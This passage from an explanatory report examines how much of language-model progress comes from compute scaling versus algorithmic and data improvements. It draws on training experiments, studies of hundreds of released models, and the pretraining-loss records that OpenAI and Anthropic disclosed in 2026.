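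They then extended all the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the transformer gives a 352x gain, dividing the budget better gives 3.7x, and everything else together gives 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. Because the gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and by that measure the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the better division of the budget for 16 percent. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain.

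### One gain that needs both

A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 and never increased its compute budget would have gained only about 77x over the LSTM. If it had instead kept the LSTM and increased its compute every year, it would have gained nothing from the transformer. The architecture caused the 352x gain, but getting it also required scale. These measurements illustrate the problem of dividing credit described in the first section.

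The pace of invention is also hard to measure because the result depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Compared with an LSTM, the models seem to gain about 63 percent in algorithmic efficiency each year, although nobody invents anything during the series. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they have a constant 2x advantage, so the growth rate is zero. A forecaster who took the 63 percent figure for a rate of discovery would wrongly expect the gains to continue even if compute stopped growing.

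Small experiments can mislead researchers for the same reason. A design that improves faster with scale may perform no better than its rival at small sizes, or even worse, so a team without the compute to test it at scale could reasonably drop it.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The obvious weakness is that the team extrapolated from runs below 10^18 operations to a budget above 10^22. Anson Ho, who led the work on the 22,000x estimate, accepts the main point about scale-dependent improvements, but he objects that the strength of this effect might itself depend on the scale of the experiments.

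The estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes of the curves. The team found that if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 operations, the total gain would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The transformer and the better division of the budget still account for most of the gain across that range, so the ranking of the improvements is fairly solid, but the 352x and 72 percent figures are much less reliable.

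The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the slope is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for transformers, but several other comparisons found little difference in slope.

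Data is a bigger omission, since Gundlach's team ran no experiments on it. Loss on a fixed body of text is also a poor way to judge better training data, which mostly helps models on other tasks. The team cites work in which one newly filtered dataset was worth about 10x, though most older web datasets were within 3x of one another.

As public counter-evidence, critics cite Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matches two 2023 model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher's published description doesn't obviously explain this result, which suggests that data or unpublished know-how can matter as much as all the small architectural changes combined. But the older model is the more compute-efficient one, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress over time.

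Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a more natural test. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks, but training it cost $73 in computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of that 600-fold drop. Much of the rest probably comes from training on filtered educational pages instead of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Another objection is that the team tested only a handful of changes, while recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 contain dozens more. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, may provide a gain of about 2x by itself. Gundlach replied that these changes came after the period he was trying to explain, which ends in early 2023. That is a good reason to leave them out of his study, but it also means his figure of under 10x is not a ceiling on the gains from small improvements since then.

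### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest dating from May 2024, gives some idea of what new designs can do. Entrants compete to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, and a year later the record was under 3 minutes.

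Some of this comes from faster software. One entrant gained 9 percent by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the library that the code runs on. But the amount of training text also fell, from 10 billion tokens to about 0.7 billion, which faster software can't explain. Entrants changed the optimizer, the position encoding, the attention pattern and the connections between blocks, among other things.

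This is a much larger gain from small changes than the 1.33x that Gundlach's team measured between early and modern transformers. But the starting recipe was poorly tuned, so the first entrants could save a lot of time just by correcting its settings. They also optimized everything for one network size and one target loss. The contest shows that many modest improvements can add up to more than 10x at a fixed scale, but not how many of them would still help in a model a thousand times larger.

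### Mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts is now a standard part of large language models. It replaces the single feedforward module in a block with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store many parameters while using only a small share of them on each token. Engineers call an ordinary transformer dense because it uses all its parameters on every token.

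Gundlach's team did not test mixture-of-experts models and assumed a constant gain of 2x from them. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the gain grows with compute. They trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula, which predicted a gain of over 7x at 10^22 operations for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. To check the prediction, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters that uses 0.85 billion per token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same trillion tokens and needed over seven times the compute.

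At the small end of the range, mixture-of-experts makes models worse. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), Li, Rothermel and colleagues did more than 2,000 training runs and found that mixture-of-experts models using 10 or 20 million parameters per token did worse than dense ones in every configuration. At 50 million and above, even badly configured versions often outperformed dense models. When the team trained the 10 and 20 million sizes on 20 times and 5 times as much data, respectively, the results looked like those at 50 million. The threshold therefore seems to depend on compute rather than network size.

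Li and colleagues also tested why the design works. When they split the feedforward module into pieces but kept every piece active, which adds no parameters, the models got worse. So the benefit seems to come from the extra stored parameters, not from the division into specialists. Loss was still falling when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as the model used on a token. Mixture-of-experts is clearly a new component, but its purpose is to increase scale by letting a model store more parameters with little extra computation per token.

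*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents, and so the same slope, as for dense networks, provided one counts only the parameters in use. It concludes that adding experts mainly shifts the constants. This theoretical result fits a fixed gain better than the growing one that Tian and colleagues measured. Nobody has yet settled which is right for the largest models.

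### Looped transformers

Looping, which runs the same blocks several times, saves memory but not compute. Many of the impressive results for looped models come from comparisons with ordinary models that have the same number of parameters and therefore use much less compute. The useful comparison is between models that use the same amount of compute, such as one that runs 5 blocks four times and one that runs 20 different blocks once.

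Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, found that models with 20 different blocks performed better than models that reused blocks. In their 116 training runs, every model applied 20 blocks' worth of computation to each token, but the looped models ran a shared group of blocks two, four or eight times. Loss was higher in models that looped more. They estimate that running a block r times is equivalent to having r^0.46 different blocks, so four passes use as much compute as four different blocks but improve the model only as much as 1.9 would. One looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The gap persisted at about 20 times the compute. Better connections between the passes raised the exponent to 0.65, which reduced the gap but did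 not eliminate it.

*SMELT* (2026) reports the opposite result, from a design that combines looping with mixture-of-experts. At equal compute, a looped dense model has fewer distinct parameters than an unlooped one, which is probably why it performs worse. The SMELT experiments ran the middle half of the blocks twice, narrowed the network to offset the compute of the extra pass, and added experts to restore the original parameter count. They also matched the two models on the memory needed for earlier tokens.

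When the two designs' use of all three resources was matched to within about 4 percent, the looped models had lower loss at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 7 to 10 percent less compute to reach the same loss at 10^20 operations, and 15 to 18 percent less at 10^21. Their scaling curve is also slightly steeper, with an exponent of 0.250 against 0.237. The team projects savings of 20 percent or more at 10^22, but for two of the three model types the uncertainty range includes zero. Looped models with three or four passes did worse than those with two.

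The largest measured saving, 18 percent, is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.22x, far smaller than the transformer's. Looping hurts performance in a dense network but improves it once experts are available to restore the missing parameters. This is functional layering on a small scale, since the value of the newer part depends on an older one.

Loss may also understate the effect of looping. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which reusing blocks barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. He also describes Mixture-of-Recursions, a design that chooses the number of passes separately for each token. The ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped design matched or beat it at larger sizes. As with mixture-of-experts, testing only the smallest model would have led to the wrong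 conclusion.

### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra loops drew wide attention to the technique in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that looping can match standard models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, a far larger saving than the compute-matched experiments above support. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this would fit either a model that loops twice or one that has more blocks.

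Whatever its design, Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT). Researchers measure this ability with a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model, answering at once, gets it right half the time. Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that this horizon had doubled about once a year. GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, an increase that would have taken two to four years on the old trend. The same group's median forecast had been 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

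The estimate is very rough. Astra scored 98 percent or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests were too easy to show its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks made of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without that assumption, the best fit for short-answer tasks is 2.5 hours, with no upper bound. One critic would say only that the horizon is above 8 minutes. The improvement is also uneven. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 55 percent for Astra, while on crosswords it rose only from 14 to 24 percent.

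Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems, so he wrote 24 new prompts and tested both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30 percent of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent and Sol's to zero. He estimates that Astra can link four or five such steps without writing them out, compared with two or three for Sol.

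Subramani suspects that looping is the reason, because a second pass gives the network another chance to look up a fact it needs only after working out the previous step. This fits the theory that depth limits how many steps a network can chain together. But Raschka credits most of Astra's success to better training recipes and data, and comparing these two models can't show which explanation is right. That would require training two versions of Astra, one looped and one not, on the same data with the same compute, which only OpenAI could do.

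## Statistical studies of hundreds of models

Outside researchers can't train two versions of GPT-6 Astra, but they can compare the hundreds of models already released. These models differ in compute, release date and developer all at once, so researchers use statistics to estimate how much of the difference in quality is associated with compute. Unlike controlled experiments, these studies include very large models, but nobody chose the models to make a fair comparison.

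### Splitting progress with a regression

A regression finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from several others. Suppose two models from 2022 scored 30 and 40 on a test, and the second used ten times as much compute as the first. A 2024 model with the same compute as the second scored 55. Using ten times the compute then seems to add 10 points, and two years of other progress 15 points. With data on hundreds of models, a regression estimates both effects together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

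Researchers usually convert the gain from everything other than compute into a compute-equivalent gain. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a 15-point gain from other sources is equivalent to using about 32 times the compute (10^1.5). If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same gain is equivalent to using 1,000 times the compute. A small error in estimating the effect of compute therefore produces a large error in the compute-equivalent gain.

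*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this number, which literally covers "everything else", to the Solow residual, the growth left over after economists account for labor and capital. Economists use that residual to measure technical progress. AI researchers call theirs algorithmic progress or software progress, although they can calculate it without examining any algorithms.

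### How a Shapley decomposition works

To divide gains that come only from combining two factors, researchers often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. They add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average the gain from adding each factor across those orders.

Suppose a model scores 30. Ten times the compute would raise the score to 42, a new training stage would raise it to 34, and both together would raise it to 56.

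| Order | Points credited to compute | Points credited to the training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 12 | 14 |
| Training stage first | 22 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 9 |

Separately, the two factors add 12 and 4 points, so the other 10 of the 26 points come from their interaction. The Shapley value splits those 10 points equally between them. The result no longer depends on which factor is counted first, but the equal split is only a convention, since removing either factor would lose all 10 points.

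In a regression, researchers usually divide up R², the share of the variation between models that the formula accounts for, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes. The factors may overlap, because newer models also tend to be larger. If compute alone accounts for 50 percent of the variation, release date alone for 40 percent and both together for 60 percent, then 30 percentage points could be credited to either. The Shapley value again splits the shared part equally, which gives compute 35 points and release date 25.

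*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives an example in which a variable with no effect on the outcome receives a positive share of the importance because it is correlated with a variable that does have an effect. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that if two factors always move together, it should be impossible to estimate the importance of either one.

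### The 231 models of 2012 to 2023

The 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach's team set out to explain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho and his colleagues collected results for more than 400 models, 231 of which had enough information to use. They measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text.

They adapted Hoffmann's scaling law by assuming that better algorithms make a network act as if it were larger and had more training text:

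L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The team left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the loss of held-out models well.

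The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The estimate covers only pretraining up to 2023, but it remains influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it as 2x to 6x a year.

Compute contributed more than algorithms to the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023. It grew about a million-fold, which accounts for 58 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The team also calculated Shapley shares for the improvement between pairs of models. In the table of these shares, "scale" combines parameters and data.

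| Earlier model | Later model | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs, Ho's team attributed 60 to 95 percent of the gains to scale. The share from algorithms fell over time. The team found no slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the most likely reason is that compute budgets grew faster after 2018.

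The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the yearly rate over nine years, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. The training experiments in the previous section suggest that much of the gain came from a few changes that helped more as scale grew.

### The 809 models of 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, corrected for guessing. Their formula is:

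log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Using ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which takes a model from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to each model.

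Between the first and last of the study's three periods, shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

The estimate of shared progress depends heavily on which periods and models are compared. The period effect is about the same in the middle period as in the last (0.70 and 0.69), so the regression shows no shared progress between them. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2x, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

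### What "80 to 90 percent" refers to

The study's most prominent result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues based this figure on only two models, the best of the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best of the last (GPT-4.5). They broke each model's score into the terms of the formula, and compute supplied 77 percent of the total for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. Each percentage is therefore a share of one model's score, in log-odds, not of the differences between models, and it depends on what amount of compute counts as zero.

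The figures for differences between models are much lower. In the Shapley decomposition, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent across the 122 from major developers. In the full sample, the three factors leave 47 percent of the variation unexplained.

The change from one leading model to the next is more informative about what drove progress. Mertens and colleagues calculated this change for the two frontier models and for two small ones. One small model was the first from a major developer to score at least 15 percent, and the other is the model that later did so with the least compute. The table gives the changes in log-odds, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

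| Contribution | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by this calculation accounts for more than all of the improvement. Among small models, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. The 50-fold figure is probably too high, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, and the model's compute figure appears to cover only the retraining.

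Compute may not account for the whole frontier gain. GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute predicted (−1.3 in the table). It may have been an inefficient model, or extra compute may improve the largest models less. In a regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase contributes 1.7, which is still the largest part of the gain but not all of it.

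The compute figures are also doubtful. For large proprietary models, the team had to rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put GPT-4.5's compute at about 4 × 10^27 operations. A commenter on Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) estimates about 2 × 10^26. With this lower figure and the original slope, compute would contribute about 1.9.

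Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the last frontier model in the analysis. Compute then contributes 1.5 of a total rise of 1.8. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10^25 operations, appears to be based on all 671 billion of its parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion on each token. Epoch AI's estimate for a later version of the model is 3.8 × 10^24 operations. With that estimate, compute would contribute only about 0.5, and most of the improvement would come from something else.

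The third problem is that the team left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute these models use while answering. As a result, the last frontier model in the sample is GPT-4.5, which has few new components. Adding the ten models back lowers the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale, though compute remains the largest factor.

### What the data can't separate

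The overlap between release date and compute affects all these studies. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined the variation that different benchmarks share and found that controlling for both release date and compute removed no more of it than controlling for release date alone, probably because later models are also larger.

Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the results in either direction. A regression underestimates algorithmic progress if the companies with the best algorithms also train on the most data, because it attributes some of the effect of their algorithms to data. It overestimates progress if companies with good algorithms use less data to save money. In the paper's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent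 a year could produce an estimate of 16.5 percent or 93 percent.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the exponent on data is about 0.37, but Ho's team got about 0.04 from their collection of models. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to that exponent, the true rate could be nine times slower. Compute requirements would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, but Ho said it was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

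These studies also count better data as better algorithms. In the 2024 study, most of the algorithmic share came from models getting more out of each token of text. Either cleaner text or a network that learns more from the same text would produce that result. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing better filtering software resembles other algorithmic research, but that buying data or paying people to build training tasks is more like buying compute, because a company can keep accumulating data and tasks by spending more.

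Loss on ordinary text leaves out most of the benefit of reinforcement learning and scaffolds. Greenblatt wrote in May 2025 that most of the previous two years' progress had come from algorithms, and that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. Mertens and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the frontier. Much of the disagreement is over reasoning models, which Greenblatt included and they did not.

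### How fast software improves each year

Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI covers estimates of software progress. Including their error ranges, the estimates run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The table lists the main ones, plus one from Greenblatt.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | Scaling law fitted to pretraining loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, after an update |
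| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | About 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher | Least compute needed for a given score | 16x or 60x | 2x to 200x, around his overall guess of 20x |
| Greenblatt | Informal judgment | 4.5x | – |
| Ho's review | Informal judgment, all training included | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) gave their own central figure of approximately 3.5x in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale. They estimated the effect of compute by comparing models within Llama families, whose members share a recipe and differ mainly in size. This avoids the overlap between compute and date, but the result depends on the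 family used. Estimated software progress is 4x a year with Llama 2, 5x with the original Llama, and 20x with Llama 3.1. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so software accounts for more of the field's improvement in that calculation.

Scher used a simpler method. For each score on a benchmark index, he tracked the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a factor of 2x to about 30,000x per year, depending on the score. The median was 16x, while a weighted average of the logarithms gave about 60x. Critics thought two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, might be inflating the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16x and the average fell to 44x.

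With so few models at each score, this method can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Scher also differs from the other studies in measuring how quickly developers can catch up with an existing model. They can train a small model on a larger one's output, which makes catching up easier but doesn't necessarily help anyone build a model better than the best so far. Ho points to a less extreme case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

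Ho's best guess for software progress is 10x a year, though he says it might change from day to day. The uncertainty is large enough that either compute or software could have contributed more. The training compute of the largest models has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If software progress is 2x a year, it accounts for 30 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, compared with 59 percent at 10x and 71 percent at 50x.

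## What the laboratories' own training records show

Estimates of software progress vary widely, partly because outsiders have to guess how the leading companies trained their models. Until late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept even the pretraining loss of their base models secret. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models on November 22, and Anthropic released its own curve on December 4. Both charts plot loss against time. Raschka would have preferred OpenAI's to plot it against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of a fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The records are much more useful for separating pretraining from everything developers add afterwards.

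### Thirteen base models on one body of code

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that when a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data often includes public benchmark questions or close variants of them, so a higher score may reflect only memorization. OpenAI mostly avoided this problem by testing every base model on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It had judged GPT-4.5 in a similar way.

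Pachocki, who wrote the post that accompanied the chart, describes pretraining as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a token in very few bits if the model assigns it a high probability. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or 1.43 bits per token, so a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up 179 kilobytes. The same code would take up 164 kilobytes with GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, and 137 with a 2026 model at about 0.76. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI credits a model at that last level with its first groundbreaking results in mathematics.

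The mathematics results came from a base model that predicts far better than any from 2023 to 2025, which fits Pachocki's thesis that other techniques mostly make use of what pretraining supplies. He also expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but this forecast has less support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

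OpenAI also reports that letting a model write out its reasoning does not lower its perplexity, so on this measure a chain of thought can't make up for weaker pretraining. But loss is an average over every token, including brackets and repeated variable names, and a model could become much better at solving problems without becoming any better at predicting those tokens. Pachocki concedes that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he also says that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss is far removed from the evaluations people act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

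### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

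| Model | Released | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002, which means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token rose by about 0.2 percent. The capability score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so OpenAI probably built both on the same base model or on very similar ones.

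This is the closest public equivalent to a controlled experiment on a frontier model, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another. The 22 points are the combined effect of these changes, which include compute that OpenAI spent outside pretraining.

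GPT-4.5, by contrast, lacked o1's reasoning training but was, by outside estimates, much larger than GPT-4o (OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size). The loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, so GPT-4.5 is not evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. But o1 had already gained 15.5 points two months earlier, with no measurable change in its base model.

By a rough estimate, the reasoning package replaced almost three years of pretraining progress. The estimate assumes that each 0.028 reduction in loss adds 10 points, which means GPT-4o would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through better pretraining alone. It also assumes that loss would have fallen at OpenAI's average rate from 2022 through 2025. The 0.028 figure comes from a single pair of models, and OpenAI had nine more months to improve its post-training before GPT-4.5, so the true figure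 could be very different.

Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, and their scores were 130, 133 and 140.

The small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence, though thezvi took it as a sign that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came after pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold 5 percent more text on average, there are fewer tokens to predict but each is harder, so a model that predicts the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o could be a real improvement even though its result looks flat. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't have this problem as long as OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer for both.

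Capability indices began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found one exception, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, where progress stayed linear. Models taking that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration came from what developers added after pretraining, and it was largest on the kinds of task they had trained for.

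We would expect equal loss and unequal scores whether post-training adds abilities or only uncovers them, so none of this refutes the strong version of Pachocki's thesis. To tell which is happening, researchers have to test what a base model can already do given enough attempts.

### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio at roughly four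 to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

The ratio is sensitive because OpenAI's earlier progress was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three and a half years' worth of progress at 0.022 a year, and then hardly moved until GPT-4.5. So the record looks like a step, a long plateau with one dip, and then a second, larger step. It is hard to tell from less than a year of models whether the second step begins a lasting faster rate.

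There are several explanations for it. The most ordinary one comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs during those two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated research and its unused compute together. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are five or six months apart and that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again in between. On this account, the fast rate of progress comes from catching up and should slow once the backlog is gone. Both scale and new components would have contributed, since the backlog included unused compute as well as inventions.

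AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore can't check how much AI assistance contributed at Anthropic. The assessment did not cover OpenAI, whose curve has the sharper break.

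The break could be partly an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord has suggested. One of his objections is that OpenAI measures loss on code, while newer models train on more code. Doubling the share of code in the training data would lower the loss on this test even if the model became no better at anything else. OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. Thezvi doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve, and the mathematics results make it likely that at least some of the change was real.

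### Why falling loss is not a measure of scale

Loss falls with scale, but it also falls with a better network design, a better optimizer or cleaner data, as the training experiments with transformers and LSTMs showed. A falling loss curve therefore doesn't prove that scale produced the gain, although people often read it that way. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data.

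凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's loss curve and a statement by its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, about training compute. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less. The lower of the two outside estimates for GPT-4.5 is 2 × 10^26. The 2026 Claude models may still have used more compute than Anthropic's earlier ones, so scale could have contributed to their gains, but those gains evidently did not depend on using more compute than the largest runs of early 2025.

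Even the amount of compute equivalent to this fall in loss is uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. If it is 0.50, GPT-4 was 0.41 above the minimum and the 2026 model was 0.26 above it. With the exponent of about 0.18 that follows from the Chinchilla data, that improvement is equivalent to about 13 times the compute. If the minimum is 0.65, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.11, which is equivalent to about 120 times the compute. The exponent comes from other text and an older training recipe, so neither number is an estimate of what OpenAI did. In either case, better methods could also account for the whole improvement.

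### Anthropic's curve and the missing jump in capability

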